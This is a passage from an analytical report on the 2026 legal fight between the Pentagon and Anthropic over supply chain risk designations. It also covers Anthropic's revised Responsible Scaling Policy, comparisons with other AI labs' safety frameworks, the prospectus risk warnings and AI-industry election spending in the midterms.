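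The rulings therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin's finding is persuasive on the orders of 27 February, which went far beyond the contract. The courts disagree mainly about the two designations of 3 March. Hegseth based both on the same facts, so the courts can't both be right about his motive.

### Two laws and a dissent

The courts also applied different definitions of a supply chain risk:

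| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The law doesn't require one in advance | Required in advance unless the need is urgent |
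| Case | No. 26-cv-01996, Northern District of California | No. 26-1049, D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert acts such as hacking, so a company that openly argues over contract terms isn't an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit did not dispute this, but held that Section 4713 is broader and does not require bad intent. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", but considered its reasons irrelevant.

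Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect the government from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being branded a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her dissent and Michael, who responded to the ruling by saying that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments.

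Each side has a reasonable reading of the text. Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where the older law has "an adversary", and judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests it means something worse than a published safety feature. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law point to other threats. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved, a rule that could by itself decide a close question of wording.

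The courts also described Anthropic's technical powers differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not technologically enforce its limits on military use, while the majority described it as "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic can't access a model that the Pentagon is already running but can train the next one to refuse. The practical effect depends on whether the Pentagon would notice before using that model. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The majority gave more weight to the chance that a refusal would appear only in combat.

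Henderson never reached the First Amendment question because she thought the law didn't cover Anthropic. So two appeals judges have found that the contract caused the exclusion, and one trial judge has found that criticism caused the government's actions. Party does little to explain the split among the three appeals judges in Washington, since Republican presidents appointed them all.

### What agencies and contractors did

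Federal agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Within days, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. Lin later found that the Pentagon and eight of these agencies had acted unlawfully.

Contractors began reviewing their use of Claude before anyone had clarified the rules. One company that had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the military dispute. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

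Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company had an incentive to make these forecasts large because it was a party to the case. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this growth little weight because her temporary order of 26 March had by then suspended the measures at issue in her case. For the same reason, Anthropic's growth in 2026 doesn't show that an official attack is harmless.

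Lin's final judgment removed the wider restrictions. National Law Review (2026) says that companies may again deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the government, and that the Pentagon may still choose another supplier. But Lin had no power over the Section 4713 designation, so contractors still had to keep Claude out of Pentagon work when told to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that this duty arises only when a contracting officer gives written instructions. The Pentagon had also asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, and these requests varied from office to office. A cautious firm could avoid the problem by dropping Claude altogether, though the law didn't require this, and Anthropic would lose more business as a result.

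### OpenAI's agreement and the missing comparison

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order summarises The Information's account of a staff message in which Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the business, so his description is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

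The terms of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon matter because OpenAI is the obvious comparison. If OpenAI obtained binding limits similar to Anthropic's and the Pentagon still welcomed it, the limits were probably not what the Pentagon objected to. If OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and relied on technical safeguards that the Pentagon could override, the appeals court's explanation is more convincing. A later amendment would be weaker evidence of motive than the original terms, because officials could have been responding to the public argument by then. Lin reached her decision without making this comparison.

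Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. His January order makes that plausible, since any company signing a new AI contract would face the same demand. But a supplier may have had concerns without raising them, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, and 38 people working on AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

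### The June export controls

The government's treatment of Anthropic was inconsistent through the spring and summer. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Nine days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

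The dates can't establish that the export controls were another punishment. A different department imposed them under different powers, and controls on powerful models can have an ordinary security purpose. Their removal after 18 days doesn't settle the question either, because officials might have resolved a real concern or decided that the measure had been a mistake. Lin did not review the export controls, so her finding of retaliation doesn't extend to them.

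### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The petition also challenges the majority's view that skipping the law's advance warning was harmless because a warning would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

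The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent. In California, the government had 60 days to appeal against Lin's judgment. An article in National Law Review, published after the D.C. Circuit ruled, reported no further action in the California case.

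### Consequences for companies that build limits into AI models

While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a company gains no legal protection from being open about its limits or having good reasons for them. Nearly every leading AI model refuses some requests. The court notes that Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. On the majority's reading, this training also counts as manipulating how the model works.

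An agency head can exclude a company over a refusal only after finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Few officials would object to a model that won't help make nerve gas. But judges who defer to the government on security will seldom overturn a finding that exclusion is necessary, so companies depend heavily on officials' restraint. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

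If many suppliers' models technically meet the definition, officials can choose which supplier to pursue, and one they already regard as a political opponent is at greater risk. This risk is still mostly a prediction. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the Section 3252 label had never before been applied to an American company, so there is no earlier case to compare with Anthropic's.

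Companies that sell to the government could move their limits out of the model and into the contract. Officials could then test a model without built-in refusals and argue about the terms separately. This might not satisfy officials, since the majority's concern was partly that Anthropic *could* enforce its contract through training. It would also weaken the limits. A model trained to refuse doesn't rely on Anthropic discovering a breach, but a written promise does, and Anthropic might never learn of one because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on the Pentagon's own systems.

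## Company safety commitments before and after political attack

On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei a deadline, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* tied the change to the Pentagon's pressure, while CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN report, found no clear link. The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it has used since September 2023 for models that could cause a catastrophe. This policy is separate from Anthropic's rules on what customers, including the military, may do with Claude.

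If Hegseth's pressure caused the revision, that would be direct evidence that political conflict weakens safety policy. Outsiders can check this more closely than most company decisions because Anthropic publishes every version of the framework with a log of changes.

### What Anthropic promised before and after

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The company tested new models for specific abilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If a model had such an ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, includes protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained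 model) and filters that block dangerous answers.

If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use equally protective stopgaps. Otherwise it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

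Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Pause training or withdraw the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
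| ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Required | Kept |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for the most capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| A model that can do a junior AI researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals | No separate requirement; the new threshold is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress |
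| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
| Plans for future safeguards | Mostly undefined | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

Under version 3.0, Anthropic would still delay if it had a clear lead over its competitors, or if it had strong evidence that they all had strong safety measures. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could greatly speed up weapons research, and a careless rival is two months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until it had adequate safeguards, or publicly invoke the footnote. Under version 3.0, neither condition for delay is met, so Anthropic could go ahead and explain its reasons in a Risk Report.

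Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compared the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and concluded that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote had always made the promise conditional. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Their view of the revision improved as they studied it, mainly because of the new reports and roadmap, although Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

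### The year before the deadline

The rewrite began long before the deadline. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, writes that he first pushed for the change in February 2025 (Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), five months before Anthropic signed the Pentagon contract it later fought over.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so his account needs some caution, but its timeline is awkward for the company. Anthropic published updates in March and May 2025 that kept the old promise, and in October Amodei wrote that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". Karnofsky says he was trying to replace the promise throughout this period. Anthropic would probably have chosen a less awkward story if it were inventing one to hide a surrender to the Pentagon.

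Anthropic also published its first Risk Report and its roadmap with the new policy, and it could hardly have written all three in the few days before the deadline. But the Pentagon had been demanding "all lawful uses" since the autumn, which could still have affected how far the final policy went or when Anthropic released it. Earlier drafts would help settle this, particularly if one from late 2025 still contained the pause.

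Version 3.0 kept both of the military limits that Hegseth objected to, and Amodei refused to drop them two days after it was published. Anthropic published the revision three days before Trump's order of 27 February, so the order can't have caused it. Earlier critics included David Sacks, who had been attacking the company since at least May 2025, but Karnofsky had also started work on the revision by then.

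### New capabilities, competition, money and law

Anthropic announced version 3.0 without mentioning the Pentagon. It gave three reasons for the rewrite: the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

Those problems had become urgent partly because AI had improved. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that such a replacement was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Higher thresholds were a bigger problem. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. He thought Anthropic could not build the required safeguards that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it nearly to a halt. The research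 institute RAND considers it impossible at present to reach the strongest level of security, which is designed to stop the most capable states.

Karnofsky also thinks the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have halted the company's work, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions as a result. The evidence on biological risk left a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous.

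Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by CP24. But Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race it expected to face.

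A pause would also cost money, so the commercial explanation is hard to separate from the safety argument. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, blames growing profit incentives for weaker commitments across the industry. Karnofsky partly supports this view, writing that declaring a higher threshold crossed could have been "extremely damaging to the company". By February, investors had already valued Anthropic at $380 billion. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the share sale added to the commercial pressure.

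New laws better explain what Anthropic added than why it dropped its pause commitment. California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring leading developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic uses a separate document to comply. Williams and Freund find Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with the reports that California and the EU expect. No law required Anthropic to drop the pause commitment, though a law that holds companies to their published promises could make them more careful about what they promise.

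Anthropic says politics influenced the revision, but that doesn't necessarily mean the attacks on the company did. If the government won't make rivals stop, a company that promises to stop alone puts itself at a greater disadvantage, whether or not officials criticise it. Trump returned to office a month before Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. Karnofsky gives more weight to design flaws in the old policy than to politics, and says it had been clear for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

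Anthropic had also started loosening the policy before Trump returned. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the company widened it to the version in the footnote. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the relevant threats didn't depend much on such people, but the exclusion also made the standard easier to meet.

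### Revisions after Trump's order

If attacks weaken safety commitments, the effect should be easiest to see after 27 February. The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four updates over the following months:

- 2 April: Anthropic made clear that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.
- 29 April: The company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
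- 26 May: It revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- 8 July: It required itself to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but stopped promising to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see it.

The April change gave outsiders more power over the company. The July restriction reduces that power, because fewer employees can check whether the public has seen a fair account. Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

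In July Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress decline enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but the new definition also makes a demanding set of safeguards less likely to apply.

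None of these updates restored the old promise to pause. But over a period that included Trump's order, two supply chain risk designations and export controls, Anthropic made small changes in both directions, none comparable to the February rewrite. This counts against the idea that official attacks quickly weaken a company's safety framework.

### Companies that the president did not attack

When the AI Safety Newsletter covered the dispute, no other AI company had faced sanctions like those against Anthropic, so the others provide a rough comparison. Most of the leading ones have their own safety frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI were among the companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Both did so in February 2025, although xAI's was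 a draft.

| Company | Political position | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criticised by officials in 2025 and attacked by Trump in 2026 | February 2026: dropped its general promise to pause | Ambiguous thresholds, a climate against regulation, and requirements too hard to meet alone |
| OpenAI | Leaders gave money to Trump's causes | April 2025: allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework | Rivals can change the overall level of risk, and other policies cover persuasion |
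| Google | No comparable attack | February 2025: added an approach to deceptive AI; September 2025: added harmful manipulation | New research and new risks |
| Meta | Moved closer to Trump after the 2024 election | February 2025: published its first framework, which included a promise to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk | The Seoul pledge |
| xAI | Owner backed Trump, then fell out with him in June 2025 | February 2025: published a draft; August 2025: published a fuller version | The Seoul pledge |

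OpenAI's revision is the most useful comparison because the company was on good terms with the administration. Ten months before Anthropic dropped the pause, OpenAI adopted an exception much like the one in Anthropic's footnote, so a company can evidently loosen its commitments without a political attack. Google was also under no comparable attack in February 2025, when it dropped an older pledge not to build AI for weapons.

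Google and Meta, by contrast, mostly expanded their commitments, either by covering more risks or by making a first set of promises. The difference may have more to do with timing than politics. Meta and xAI were writing their first frameworks under an international pledge, while Anthropic was revising a policy whose hardest requirements were about to apply.

All the rivals' changes in the table came before Trump's order, so they can't show whether other companies retreated after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Later versions of their frameworks could, but the evidence would be ambiguous. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A rival that weakened its promises after February 2026 might be following Anthropic's example rather than reacting to Trump's attack on it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect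 of the general political climate, because all five companies operated in it.

Even if Anthropic, the company under political attack, were the only one of the five to loosen its safety commitments, that would be weak evidence that the attack was the cause. If politics had no effect and each company was equally likely to be the one that loosened, the chance of it being Anthropic would be 20%, well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Reaching 5% would require twenty companies, with only one attacked. At least two of the five, Anthropic and OpenAI, loosened their commitments, and with two, the chance that the attacked company is among them rises to 40%.

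### The order against "woke AI"

Trump had already put a different kind of pressure on AI companies with an order he signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions or test results. A supplier whose model breaks the rules may have to pay for its removal.

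Companies responded mainly by measuring bias. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of its models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. In April, before the order, Meta had said that leading models historically leaned left and that it was trying to correct this in its Llama models.

Anthropic published the test that Fortune covered in November 2025, a month after Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. The test gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposite sides on political topics. For example, a model might have to argue for a Democratic health policy and then for a Republican one. It passed if it answered both requests with similar depth and willingness.

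| Model | Company | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, so small differences near the top deserve little weight, although two rivals did score higher than Anthropic. The scores also don't match the companies' political positions, since Meta had moved towards Trump and came last. A model can treat two sides alike and be wrong about both, so a high score for even-handedness doesn't show that a model is accurate.

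Political neutrality and protection against catastrophe are separate commitments. A model's political slant does not show whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. The thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy concern weapons, sabotage and automated research, not political bias. Within about three months, Anthropic published evidence of its neutrality and gave up its promise to pause, so a single judgement about "AI safety" would miss that the two commitments had moved in different directions.

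The order is a more plausible case of companies responding to political pressure than the February revision. Officials asked for neutrality, and publishing a bias test costs a company far less than stopping work on a new model. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to show that their models were fair, because they have customers in both parties.

### What Anthropic told investors

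Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, eight months after Trump's order. Without naming Trump, the company warned that its safety views could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said officials might open investigations, enforce rules selectively, or treat it worse than its rivals over government contracts and staff visas.

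In June, after the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, the company switched them off for every customer to make sure it complied. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that similar restrictions could return and that the Pentagon's designation might cause material losses. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, had described the government's power to shut the company down as an obstacle to the sale.

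Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so a warning there does not mean that the company expects the problem to happen. SpaceX had also warned investors about damaged relations with the government, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic went further by warning that officials' opinions of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners.

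Less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue came from contracts with government agencies. Losing all of them would have directly cost it little, while halting work on new models could have put the rest of its revenue at risk. Commercial pressure is therefore a more likely reason that Anthropic dropped the pause than fear of losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic could also defy officials at less expense than a company that depended on government contracts, provided its other customers stayed.

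Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's stronger wording, that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior". Either version counts against the prediction that companies under attack fall silent. But Anthropic was describing its advocacy rather than its safety commitments, and its board can still change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as it did in February.

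## Election spending by AI companies and its results

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose sister super PACs campaigned in the 2026 midterms for candidates who want stricter AI rules. Their main opponent was Leading the Future, which raised most of its money from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both sides claimed success after the vote on 3 November, but their claims look less impressive when checked against federal filings.

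### Two networks with an arm in each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports a single, lighter set of federal rules that would override stronger state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from federal filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife together. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which began months after Leading the Future to oppose it.

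| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future copied this structure from Fairshake, the crypto industry's network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. Separate arms make it easier to support both parties, because an advert for a Democrat carries the name Think Big, and Democratic voters may never learn that the same donors fund Republicans through American Mission.

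*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in the primaries in Florida's 25th congressional district. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, whom Moskowitz beat in November. OpenAI's president thus helped fund the Democrat and Anthropic's allies the Republican, the reverse of the party split some might expect.

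Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the ban on using Anthropic's gifts for campaigning surprised many people. The ban matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend other donors' money on elections.

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. That is nearly four times the highest estimates for the two networks combined. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Musk has large businesses outside AI, so his spending is weak evidence of what the AI industry wanted from the election.

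### Reconciling the totals

Fundraising claims are the least reliable figures. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By mid-October, its lead committee had reported raising $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, which also explains how easily spending can be counted twice. Most of the lead committee's spending was transfers to its own affiliates, which then bought the adverts.

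| Network | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $52.2 million | The lead committee's outgoings to 14 October, including $47 million passed to other committees | Libnanews |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Independent expenditures on federal races to 22 November | Citation Needed |
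| Public First | More than $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by the group's own count | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | $23.3 million | Independent expenditures on federal races to 22 October | Citation Needed |

Independent expenditures are the best basis for comparison because they are payments for or against a named candidate and groups have to report them. The $37.3 million for Leading the Future is close to the sum of two separate press counts. TechCrunch found $27.4 million in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. WIRED found about $10 million in the general election, according to Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

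That leaves about $17 million of the higher figure to explain. Campaigns for governor, which federal filings on congressional races leave out, account for only a small part of it. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports $800,000 for a candidate in Kansas. The rest may have gone to staff, polling and adverts about AI policy that name no candidate. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. This makes it harder to see what the money bought.

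Public First's gap is larger, at about $40 million. Some of that is spending after 22 October, and another $3 million is a transfer to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law. But most of the $40 million probably went on the nonprofit's public education work, which Anthropic's restricted gifts were meant to fund. If so, the $63 million total fairly measures Public First's whole political effort but greatly overstates what it spent on getting people elected.

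### Why a high win rate can mean little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When Bloomberg counted, 41 had won and two races were undecided, including the Senate contest in Mississippi, which puts the group's final win rate between 85% and 90%. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 (59%) won.

Suppose a super PAC gives $10,000 to each of 90 candidates in safe seats, who all win, and $5 million to each of 10 candidates in close races, who all lose. Its win rate is 90% even though 98% of its money went to losing candidates.

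Fairshake's results show the same problem to a lesser degree. It claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to the losing side.

Leading the Future also did worse by money than by number of candidates. It spent about $29 million supporting people, as opposed to attacking them. At least a quarter of that went to four losers:

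- Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, received about $5 million.
- Jesse Jackson Jr. received $1.4 million in an Illinois Democratic primary, where Public First's Democratic arm spent against him, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- The Republican House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina received over $500,000 each.

Flint's race was too close to call on election night, as was that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Gomez eventually lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours strict AI rules, had spent $300,000 supporting her.

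Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The networks had a good reason to concentrate on primaries, where adverts can have more effect because few people vote and many candidates are little known. But a candidate who wins a safe seat in November would nearly always have won it without help. The spending may still gain the networks access to the new member of Congress, which a win rate doesn't measure.

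Public First's 59% win rate needs the same caution. It backed fewer candidates than its rival, and several of those who lost were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. But its record looks even worse when measured by spending, because more than half of its independent expenditures in White's October count supported one losing candidate.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores was a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

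Estimates of the money spent in support of Bores vary. White's tracker shows $13.2 million from Public First's Democratic arm, and several news reports say about $15 million. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the pro-safety groups together. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for and against Bores from the two networks supports the lowest figure, since it almost exactly equals that $13.2 million plus the $8.16 million spent against him.

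Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. His defeat had some value to Leading the Future as a warning. The network has to show that it will carry out its threats against people who write state AI laws, and legislators elsewhere now know that writing such a law can bring $8 million of attacks. But Bores had considerably more AI money behind him than against him, so the attacks are at most part of the reason he lost.

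The industry also gained little from Lasher's win. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores in Congress. Unlike Bores, he also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to an article published by Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules. Leading the Future's statement on election night didn't mention Bores.

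Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. A backlash could explain the rise in his support, but so could the $13 million or more his allies spent telling voters who he was, and the polls can't show which mattered more.

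The damage to Leading the Future's own finances is clearer. Brockman had planned to give it another $25 million but backed out after what Bloomberg called massive pushback from OpenAI's employees over the Bores race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that dates his decision to September. The cancelled gift was about three times what the network had spent on defeating Bores. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesman that he wouldn't donate again, though he had given just $500,000.

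### Darline Graham

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other general election candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission supported Graham, as did Building the Future, a super PAC that the network created late in the campaign to help candidates who favour data centres. Andrews won, and Graham took 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

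Most accounts put the two committees' spending on Graham at $4.8 million, but Bloomberg reported just over $4.1 million and White's tracker later showed $5.2 million. A filing listed by Citation Needed shows that American Mission spent $374,286 in June on Lindsey Graham, who was then running in the Republican primary for the same seat. The higher figure may include this sum, since adding it to $4.8 million gives about $5.2 million. On the other side, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists no AI money for Andrews.

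Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one race isn't enough to show that. Building the Future joined the contest in the final weeks, when the seat already looked at risk, and candidates in trouble often lose even if the extra money wins them some votes. Republicans also lost where AI groups spent very little. Roger Marshall, the senator from Kansas, had $81,000 in support from AI groups and lost to a Democrat.

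### Exit polls and the swing to Democrats

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Both figures are high for an issue that candidates had barely discussed in earlier elections. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry.

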